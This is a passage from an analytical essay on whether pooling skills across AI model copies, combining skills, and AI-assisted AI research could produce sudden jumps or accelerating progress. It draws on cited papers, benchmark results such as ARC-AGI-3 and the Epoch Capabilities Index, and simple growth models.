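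Mowshowitz also argued that employers and schools spend years training a person, while few companies have made a comparable investment in adapting a model to one job. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably work for Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. He added that for many useful tasks, such as long programming projects, models were failing for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job.

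*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that argues for having models keep notes, estimates how long a model could keep adding to them. It assumes that the model can read a million tokens at once, needs half of that for its current task and completes ten tasks a day. If it writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes per task, it can work for 50 days before the other half is full. By then, a new model may be available that can take over the notes and compress them. The essay proposes training models to write better notes by rewarding a model when a fresh copy does well after reading its notes.

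For a single deployment, this may be enough. It works less well for pooling, because at the same rate 1,000 copies would write 10 million tokens of notes a day, 20 times the available space. The system would have to choose which notes each copy reads, and a copy can't search for a lesson without some sign that it might exist. Training can compress many notes into weights of a fixed size, though at the risk of forgetting. But people can read, correct and delete notes, and a customer can keep its own private. Published notes can also reach other companies' models. A commenter on the essay pointed out that public documents become training data for the next generation of models, which makes publishing a slow form of continual learning.

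*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested both approaches on new subjects, facts that had changed since training, and tasks in which agents build on earlier work. Compressing past text made models more efficient but did little to help them learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, but noisy rewards disrupted it. These results give some support to Patel's view on new skills, but they don't show that every job requires new skills. The rule about the port would fit easily in a note, but an experienced customs agent's sense that a shipment looks suspicious might not.

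### Waiting for results

More copies provide more experience per day, but they can't make results arrive sooner. If a company needs six months to find out whether a product has succeeded, then five rounds of learning, each building on the last, take two and a half years with ten copies or 10,000. More copies can try more products in each round and may need fewer rounds, but each round would still take six months. Cursor can retrain every five hours partly because programmers respond to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, though each response should be clearer because the user will judge a finished result.

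Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the broader argument that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that the data for most jobs doesn't exist yet. The internet contains a huge amount of working code but only advice and commentary about negotiating or running a company. A better learning algorithm can't learn from data that nobody has collected. Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap either, because they would have to predict how customers and competitors will respond, and those people may not know themselves until they face the choice. He agrees with Patel that deployment is the way to get this experience, but he expects it to be slow and expensive, and customers have to agree to share the data.

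Greenblatt pointed to a different limit on speed. He estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, and he expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run, over 3,000 times as much. If a model could learn as much as a person from the same experience and computation, companies would already have enough computing power to make it vastly superhuman. He concluded that models will probably need more data or computation than people do to learn the same thing, at least at first. If so, Patel's model might take longer to become a superintelligence after it started learning on the job.

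Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks a large group of copies can make up for how poorly each one learns. In the scenario, developers retrain their model on recent work every week and eventually every day, before they find a more elegant method. Cursor's cycle is already shorter than that, though for a narrower purpose. In a later reply to Patel, Kokotajlo imagined a group of agents that notices it lacks a skill, builds practice environments and sends out tens of thousands of copies to collect data. He thought the group could learn many jobs faster than people do, even if it needed 1,000 times as much data as a person. He made an exception for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

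## Whether combining skills produces sudden jumps

Cursor's loop brings small improvements every few hours. Pooling like this can speed up progress without causing a jump. Small gains can still produce a sudden change if they complete a long chain of steps, if each new skill combines usefully with many old ones, or if a company holds the gains back and releases them together.

### Long chains of steps

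Suppose a job has *n* steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. The agent then finishes the job with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10-step job | 100-step job | Length of job it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% | 3 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
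| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column resembles METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI looks for changes in the pace of AI progress, it takes the logarithm of this horizon, because progress then follows a roughly straight line, while the same steady progress looks explosive without the logarithm.

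How suddenly an agent becomes able to finish long jobs depends on how its error rate falls. To go from finishing 10% of ten-step jobs to finishing 90%, an agent has to cut its errors per step from about 21% to 1%. For 100-step jobs, it has to cut them from 2.3% to 0.1%. Both are roughly twentyfold reductions, so if errors halve every six months, either takes a little over two years. If success per step instead rises by five percentage points a year, the change takes almost four years for ten-step jobs and about five months for 100-step jobs. A job with many steps therefore doesn't guarantee a sudden jump. These figures also assume that any error fails the job, so they underestimate agents that notice and correct their mistakes.

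Acquiring a single missing skill can cause a much sharper change. Suppose an agent is 98% reliable on nine steps of a job but only 5% reliable on the tenth, so it finishes 4% of jobs. If it acquires the tenth skill from another system and becomes 98% reliable there too, it finishes 82%. This is the most direct way for transfer to produce a jump, but it works only when the agent is already reliable on the other steps. If it were 80% reliable on those nine, the same transfer would raise its success rate from under 1% to 13%.

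### More skills, many more combinations

With *n* skills there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 skills make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. If two systems have ten skills each, with none in common, each has 45 pairs, for a total of 90. Pooling the skills adds another 100 pairs, each made of one skill from each system. The number of triples grows even faster, from 120 with 10 skills to 1,140 with 20.

Most of these combinations will be useless. If one new pair in 50 is useful, the 100 new pairs contain about two useful ones. Finding them by testing all 100 pairs, at five tests a week, would take 20 weeks.

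In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this idea. He modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. Each successful combination becomes material for further combinations. But potential combinations multiply so quickly that their number soon stops limiting growth. The paper's main theme is that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn potential ideas into something usable.

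A laboratory that tests 20 combinations a month, 2% of which work, makes a discovery every two and a half months on average, whether it has 1,000 untested combinations or a million. Pooling more skills would speed up discovery only if the laboratory could also test faster or guess better which combinations will work. AI might help with both, especially in programming, where a computer can check the result in seconds. It would help less with a new drug or a business plan. A jump from combining skills therefore seems to require a sudden increase in testing capacity, or one combination far more valuable than the rest.

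### Gains that arrive on release day

If a company's best model improves by 14 points a year on some index and the company releases a new version every six months, the public sees seven points of progress in a day. By AI Impacts' formula this isn't a jump, because seven points is the usual progress for the six months since the last version. But a customer who found the old model just short of useful may experience the release as a sudden change.

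Some ways of pooling skills make gains arrive together. DeepSeek distils more than ten specialist models into one during a single stage of training, so users receive all their skills at once. Frequent retraining spreads gains out, because few build up between releases.

### A theory of how models combine skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to explain why larger models can combine skills in ways they are unlikely to have seen. They imagine that understanding a passage of text requires *k* skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing what a city council does. They make three main assumptions:

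- Each passage draws its skills independently and at random from a very large set.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the passage, and its mistakes on them closely follow its avoidable errors in predicting text.
- Prediction improves with scale as earlier experiments found.

One such experimental result, for a family of models called Chinchilla, is

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

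where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text. The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the avoidable part, and multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten roughly halves it.

The argument extends to pairs of skills by joining passages two at a time. A model makes a mistake on a joined passage about twice as often as on a single one, so a new model with half the avoidable loss makes mistakes on joined passages about as often as the old model did on single passages. Each joined passage uses 2*k* random skills, which we can also treat as *k* random pairs. The mathematics that guaranteed the old model a certain competence at single skills therefore guarantees the new model the same competence at pairs. Another tenfold increase in scale extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and the next to groups of eight.

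A smooth decline in loss can therefore accompany a very large increase in the number of skill combinations a model can handle. With 1,000 skills, there are about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four. No training set could contain examples of every group of four, so a model competent at even a tenth of them must have learned to combine skills it never saw together.

Arora and Goyal don't predict a jump, however. They prefer the term "slow emergence", since performance on most tasks improves gradually as models grow, and their theory requires ten times the scale to double the number of skills combined. The theory covers only passages like those in the training data, so it leaves out combinations that nobody's writing calls for, such as two skills from unrelated deployments. It is also about understanding text, which doesn't require a model to carry out a long series of actions that depend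 on one another.

### Whether training teaches models to combine skills

A model that learns 20 skills separately may not be able to use them together. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) shows that a developer can't train a model on every combination, because 100 skills arranged in sequences of five steps give ten billion possible tasks. So the model has to recognise that a new task is a combination and work out which skill to use at each step.

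In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, reinforcement learning on separate skills often brought models above 69% on those skills. But models that had mastered two skills almost always failed on problems that needed both. Training did help with combinations when the two skills were closely related and the model had practised both enough.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a small Qwen model for the same number of steps. One version practised single operations, such as inserting a 4 into the list 1, 2, 3. The other practised sequences of operations, such as inserting one number, deleting another and then inserting a third. Practising single operations often made the model better at them but didn't reliably help with sequences, while practising sequences helped with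 both.

The difference was largest on a task in which the model had to work through several branches and then merge the results. Every version could do the individual operations almost perfectly. But as the full problems grew longer, the model trained on single operations quickly fell to near-zero accuracy. The model trained on full tasks also declined, but it did substantially better. He and colleagues give two reasons: errors compound, and a model partway through a sequence has to continue from its own earlier results, which can look unlike the tidy starting points in single-operation practice.

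This counts against the idea that pooled skills combine by themselves. If the pattern in these small models holds for larger ones, a student model like Xiaomi's, where each specialist grades only its own subject, may need practice on tasks that mix subjects before it gains much from having several skills.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) got more encouraging results in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 3 × 5 + 7 = 22). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with structures they hadn't seen. They learned calculations that split evenly into two parts before they learned long chains, and they continued to struggle when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side of the expression. The way skills are combined may therefore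 matter as much as the skills themselves.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where a model with two skills did much better than models with only one. They gave a small model arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. Some puzzles gave the starting number and asked for the result, and others did the reverse. The model could work through the steps forwards or backwards. Models that learned only one strategy levelled off at about 60% or 50% on harder puzzles, depending on the strategy, even with reinforcement learning. A model that had learned both strategies chose between them at random at first, but reinforcement learning quickly taught it which one suited each puzzle, and it reached at least 95%.

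Most of the improvement came from choosing strategies well. In the report's terms, the model already had coverage, and training gave it a good router. A larger system could also gain a good router abruptly, if a developer had spent months adding skills that the model didn't yet know when to use. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear during reinforcement learning, so the model could only use strategies it already had.

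### Letting the scaffold do the combining

A scaffold can also split a long task into several short ones. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model inside a scaffold called a recursive language model, which keeps a long document out of the model's input. The model writes code that divides the document into pieces, sends the pieces to fresh copies of itself and combines their answers. Each copy then gets the kind of short, familiar input it already handles well, even when the whole task is new.

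The model trained on short tasks and was tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, it trained on documents of up to 64,000 tokens containing two hidden items and was tested on documents of two to four million tokens containing eight. Performance on the long tasks closely followed performance in training. Without a scaffold, the model often did better on short tasks during training but improved less on long ones.

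The method also transferred between subjects. A model that had practised finding problems with similar writing styles got better at finding similar mathematics problems, because it could divide and compare the material in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 27 billion weights on artificial exercises that imitated single steps in the scaffold. In the same scaffold, the trained model scored 26.9% higher than the original on average across eight difficult tests and used about half as many tokens.

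These results help explain why practice on single operations failed in He and colleagues' experiments, where one model had to keep track of the whole sequence. A scaffold that keeps each step familiar can let a model apply separately learned skills to a much longer task, so a better scaffold might make many existing skills usable at once. But in the scaffold experiments, the model had to learn to use the scaffold, and its performance rose over the course of training.

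### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI models already gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a paper mainly by Google researchers, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One example was three-digit addition, which models could barely do until they reached a certain size, when their scores rose sharply. According to an explainer from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the paper also described such abilities as unpredictable, because extrapolating from smaller models would have missed them.

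The 2023 Stanford paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* replied that the jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right only 12.5% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 73% of the time. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit for correct digits, they found smooth improvement and could use it to predict the sudden rise in the original score.

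This is the same arithmetic as in long chains. The Google group had anticipated it, warning in their paper that all-or-nothing scores "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". But an all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. An accountant has little use for a sum with only two of its three digits correct, so a user can experience a real jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly.

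The Stanford reply also left open whether anyone can predict such jumps. The researchers chose their smoother measures after the jumps had appeared. According to CSET, a suitable measure is much harder to devise for a complicated task, such as planning a biological attack. In competitions run by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later, but forecasters in 2022 were much more accurate about 2023.

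The quanta hypothesis, also from 2023, allows for both smooth and sudden progress. As *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) summarises it, models learn skills as separate units, some of which are far more common in text than others. If a model learns the common skills first, each later skill affects a smaller share of the text, and thousands of tiny improvements add up to a smooth curve. Someone who needs one particular skill still sees it appear suddenly. On this view, an index of general capability could rise steadily while scores on individual tests jump.

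### How often technology jumps

To estimate how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve (32%) had at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress. These jumps made up about 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress. The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as rough upper limits for technology in general.

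The two trends in AI were smoother. Neither the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor AlexNet, a neural network that made a famous advance in recognising images in 2012, showed a jump of more than ten years. But ten years is a very high threshold for AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of the same research, mentions that chess programs were four years ahead of their trend at one point in 2008, and a jump of that size in general capability today would surprise almost everyone.

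Some of the historical jumps resemble the case of a missing skill. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners of the time, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Over the next 16 years aeroplanes gained both speed and range. The first to cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. On AI Impacts' figures, that flight put the speed of delivering weapons across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Earlier gains in speed had not affected this measure because aeroplanes lacked the range to make the crossing.

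Intercontinental missiles did the same in 1957, and Grace thinks someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted it. An unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so any rocket with that range would also be far faster than any aeroplane. Forecasters could look for similar cases in AI by tracking the individual skills a job requires, including those that don't yet affect the overall result.

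Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### A steady index and a sudden score

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a single score based on at least four tests, from a pool that Epoch AI put at more than three dozen in 2025. The best score has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that rate at 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't use extended reasoning. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026,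 or about 16 points a year.

Globaia's website, which reproduces Epoch's data, lists a newer best score of 174. The page has no date, and Epoch's estimates for older models change between editions, so comparing 174 with 167 would not give a reliable new rate.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 are very different. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how efficiently players use their actions. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. In July, ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

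AI Impacts' formula doesn't give a useful size for this jump because it divides by the earlier rate of progress, which is about zero since the early models made none. Half a year of scores is also too little for a well-established trend. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in capability, but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

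The design of the test may explain part of the suddenness. ARC Prize says a player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, identify a goal and carry out a plan. If success required all four and they were independent, a player that was 27% reliable at each would score about 0.5%, and one that was 89% reliable would score about 63%. Results are also closer to all or nothing because the best models, once they understood the rules, generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

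Astra was therefore close to the trend on the index and far above earlier models on ARC-AGI-3. Both can be true because a 60-point rise on one test adds only 1.5 points to a simple average of 40 tests. The economic effect could still be much larger than the change in the index if that one test happened to measure the last skill missing from an important job.

### Tracing a jump to combination

The clearest evidence that combining parts caused a jump comes from testing Astra in two different scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for it. These are ARC Prize's results at four levels of reasoning effort:

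| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same model, so the difference comes from what surrounds it. More computing doesn't explain the gain, because the memory features reduced Astra's token use by 49% on the games it solved both ways at the same level of effort. Adding one missing component raised a capable model's score from middling to nearly perfect. However, OpenAI made both the model and the memory features, so this result doesn't show improvements from separate deployments combining.

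Outside developers got a similar result five weeks before Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists their system, Tycho, as scoring 100% on 29 July 2026. In Tycho, one model plays the game and can hand planning to a separate builder, which works with a tested, runnable model of the rules. Tycho's score is on the public demonstration games, which developers can study in advance, so it isn't comparable with the other scores. Like the result from Land's team on ARC-AGI-2, it suggests that a well-designed system can outperform single models for a while.

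The scores don't show why Astra did so much better than the spring models in the standard scaffold. OpenAI may have combined specialists, trained for longer, used a larger model, or done all of these. A developer could measure the effect of combining specialists by testing versions of a model from before and after the combination on tasks that need several of the specialists' skills at once.

The best candidate for a jump in the index is an increase in the pace of improvement. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It says the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Reasoning models grew out of a prompting method that users had discovered, so a discovery made outside the training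 process did end up in several companies' models. More computing power and AI's help with AI research may also have contributed to the faster pace.

There was little sign of a jump when the change happened. In Epoch AI's figures, the top score for a reasoning model rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 142.7 in December. At the old rate of eight points a year, that gain would have taken about nine months instead of three, which makes it a jump of six months. At the new rate of 14 points a year, the jump is only two months, and the margins of error on the two scores are wide enough that it could have been even smaller.

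## Feedback from pooled gains into AI development

One possible reason progress sped up after 2024 is that AI helps with AI research. If that help grows as models improve, each gain brings the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. A standard model from the economics of innovation shows why an explosion might not follow, and what pooling gains could add.

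### When feedback accelerates

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Let *R* be research effort. The model is

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling effort only doubles growth, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of *A* slows growth by 19% unless effort rises.

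When people do the research, effort rises only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Now suppose AI does all the research and *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If β is greater, AI still helps, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. It also shows what happens if sharing quadruples effective research effort once, at the start.

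| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| β = 0.3, with sharing | 6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| β = 0.7 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| β = 0.7, with sharing | 6 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.4 |

With β at 0.3 and no sharing, quality becomes infinite in the equation in less than eight years. A limit the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the growth before then.

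### What sharing adds

Quadrupling effort doubles growth in both cases, but it doesn't change whether growth speeds up or slows down. With β at 0.7, sharing brings the fifth doubling forward from month 81 to month 40. By then the easier ideas are gone, and the next doubling takes a year, which is how long the first one took without sharing.

Sharing changes the condition for acceleration only if its benefit keeps growing with capability. Suppose that each doubling of *A* also multiplies the benefit of sharing by 2^*s*. Then *R* rises in proportion to *A*^(1 + *s*), and growth accelerates if

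λ(1 + *s*) > β

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, *s* has to be more than 0.4, which means each doubling of software quality would have to make sharing at least 32% more valuable.

Sharing could make growth accelerate by reducing duplicated work. Ten agents may seldom repeat each other's experiments, but a million similar agents probably would, so a shared record of what agents have tried becomes more useful as their number grows. The model represents this reduction in duplication as a higher λ. If sharing raised λ from 0.5 to 0.8, growth would accelerate even with β at 0.7.

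The experiments on sharing so far give little reason to count on this. Even with access to one another's findings, agents sometimes duplicated experiments or got stuck on the same idea. But nobody has measured *s*, the change in the benefit of sharing from one generation of research agents to the next.

### Chips and slow experiments

Research effort isn't only thinking. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, we can write

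*R* = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If AI quadruples the labour while the number of chips stays the same, *R* only doubles. With λ at 0.5, growth then rises by 41% instead of doubling. The limit is stricter if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, because extra labour then adds nothing once all the chips are in use.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to find out which case is closer to reality. The most direct attempt, which used variation in the relative prices of labour and computing, was inconclusive. The paper also cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went to experiments. Sharing can save some of that computing by letting a team skip an experiment that has already failed elsewhere, but it can't supply more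 chips.

Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about getting around these limits. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they argue that fully automated AI research could set off very fast progress without more chips, because historical evidence suggests that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. They accept that training a model from scratch takes months and that experiments need a lot of compute. But better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for both, so the same chips could run more and more experiments. This would help less if experiments have to grow along with the models.

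The time a gain takes to return to research also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay and how much of each gain survives testing, training and deployment. Researchers can use an improved scaffold the day someone finishes it, while a skill that has to enter a model's weights must wait for a training run. Improvements shared as text or code could therefore feed back sooner, even if changes to the weights bring larger gains.

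A slower loop runs through the wider economy. Better AI earns more money, which pays for chips, and more use of AI produces more data. The model Patel describes, which learns from all its copies at work, would strengthen the data part of this loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that economic feedback can cause acceleration even when feedback through research alone is too weak to do so, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

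### Whether algorithmic improvements multiply

Pooling is most valuable if improvements multiply. Suppose two companies each find a different way to halve the computing needed for training. Using both methods cuts the requirement to a quarter if they work independently, but the second method adds nothing if it removes the same waste as the first.

To test how two improvements combine, a researcher could train four versions of a model: one with neither improvement, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. Removing improvements from a finished system one at a time, called an ablation, is a cheaper but less complete test. If two methods do the same job, removing either one appears to have no effect, even though removing both would greatly reduce performance.

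The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, has produced a long series of improvements that build on one another. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, 82 steps made training 33 times faster, an average gain of 4.4% per step. The gains compounded because each one applied to an already faster program. Adding 82 gains of that size would have made training only 4.6 times faster.

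The contest doesn't show that gains found separately would combine this well. Each contestant started from the current record and had to beat it, so an idea that didn't work with the earlier improvements never entered the list. METR, which studied the contest, estimated that a 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, a 33-fold gain represents about 5,600 hours. A shared list of failed ideas might save some of this time. METR also let six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version of the program, and they made only small contributions.

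The size of an improvement can also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on small models and found that the main innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. An earlier estimate of the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. Much of the missing gain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing. According to Cunningham and colleagues' account of these results, algorithms for the initial stage of training improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about eightfold and nearly a hundredfold.

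A thousand agents testing ideas on small models could therefore miss some of the best ideas and share others that stop helping at full size. Someone would have to repeat the promising tests at larger scales, using computing power that is already scarce. If the best improvements help only when training runs keep growing, software alone can't sustain the acceleration for long. But developers may have found so many methods that suit large models because they expected to build larger models. If the supply of chips were fixed, they might look for different methods.

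### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a small working example of feedback, because it used Gemini models to help make their successors cheaper to train. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models build on the best versions. AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

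Those two figures also imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would save only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues predict growth spurts because of limits like this. AI quickly improves the parts it is good at, and then the remaining parts hold back the total. If training consists of two processes that take 50 hours each, making one instantaneous would only double the overall speed. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, as with AlphaEvolve's calculation, and less with choosing a new architecture.

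Pooling could lengthen such a spurt if one agent is good at fast calculations, another at cleaning data and a third at designing practice tasks. It would help little with any part of AI development that none of them can improve.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues turned the condition for acceleration into quantities that companies could measure. Three numbers must multiply to more than 1:

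(λ/β) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better software) > 1

The ratio λ/β can be estimated from historical growth rates. When software quality grows at a steady rate, the gains from extra research effort offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software quality and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes the ratio 1.

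For the last number, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The relationship between index scores and training compute implies that doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points, which makes the last number 6.5 on the logarithmic scale they use. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that one more point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

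The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic engineers later said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, the gain would be 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase over those 16 points. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

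They also describe estimating the middle number from research on the trade-off between training and running a model, which suggests that one extra index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on research depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Even at 30%, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, and the trade-off estimates date from 2023.

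The conclusion depends on the assumed rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, λ/β rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough. But the index fits the threefold figure better. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, threefold software progress implies a rise of 16 to 18 points a year, close to the recent rate, while tenfold progress would imply about 25.

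Even if the condition holds, the acceleration could be narrow. AI that is very good at optimising code and passing benchmarks may speed up further optimisation without getting much better at, say, running a company. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in everything at once.

### What companies count

AI companies publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, and that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Both figures measure the amount of code, which can rise much faster than useful research.

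Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic's own models rated the work. The figure doesn't measure a speed-up either. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 35% faster. The gain could be much smaller if people still had to check everything.

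OpenAI's RSI Index, named after recursive self-improvement, tests models on tasks such as repairing research systems, speeding up programs for AI chips and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese-language review, points out that OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks or their weights. It adds that the index measures whether a model can take part in AI research, not whether each improvement makes the next one easier. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and saw no upward trend.

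A direct test of feedback would compare how well an improved system and its predecessor make further improvements. Huxiu describes a system called AIDE² that ran for eight days without human help and produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it hadn't seen. Nobody showed that the final version was better than the original at improving another system. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) finds that some systems have become better at producing updates in limited settings, as the Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have done with its scaffold. But Wen concludes that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

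Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. This seems to contradict Cunningham and colleagues, but he and they may mean different things by the term. In a July 2026 note, METR researchers explain that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous progress or for faster-than-exponential growth. AI can clearly help build its successors without the feedback being strong enough to keep accelerating progress.

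### Anthropic's progress in 2026

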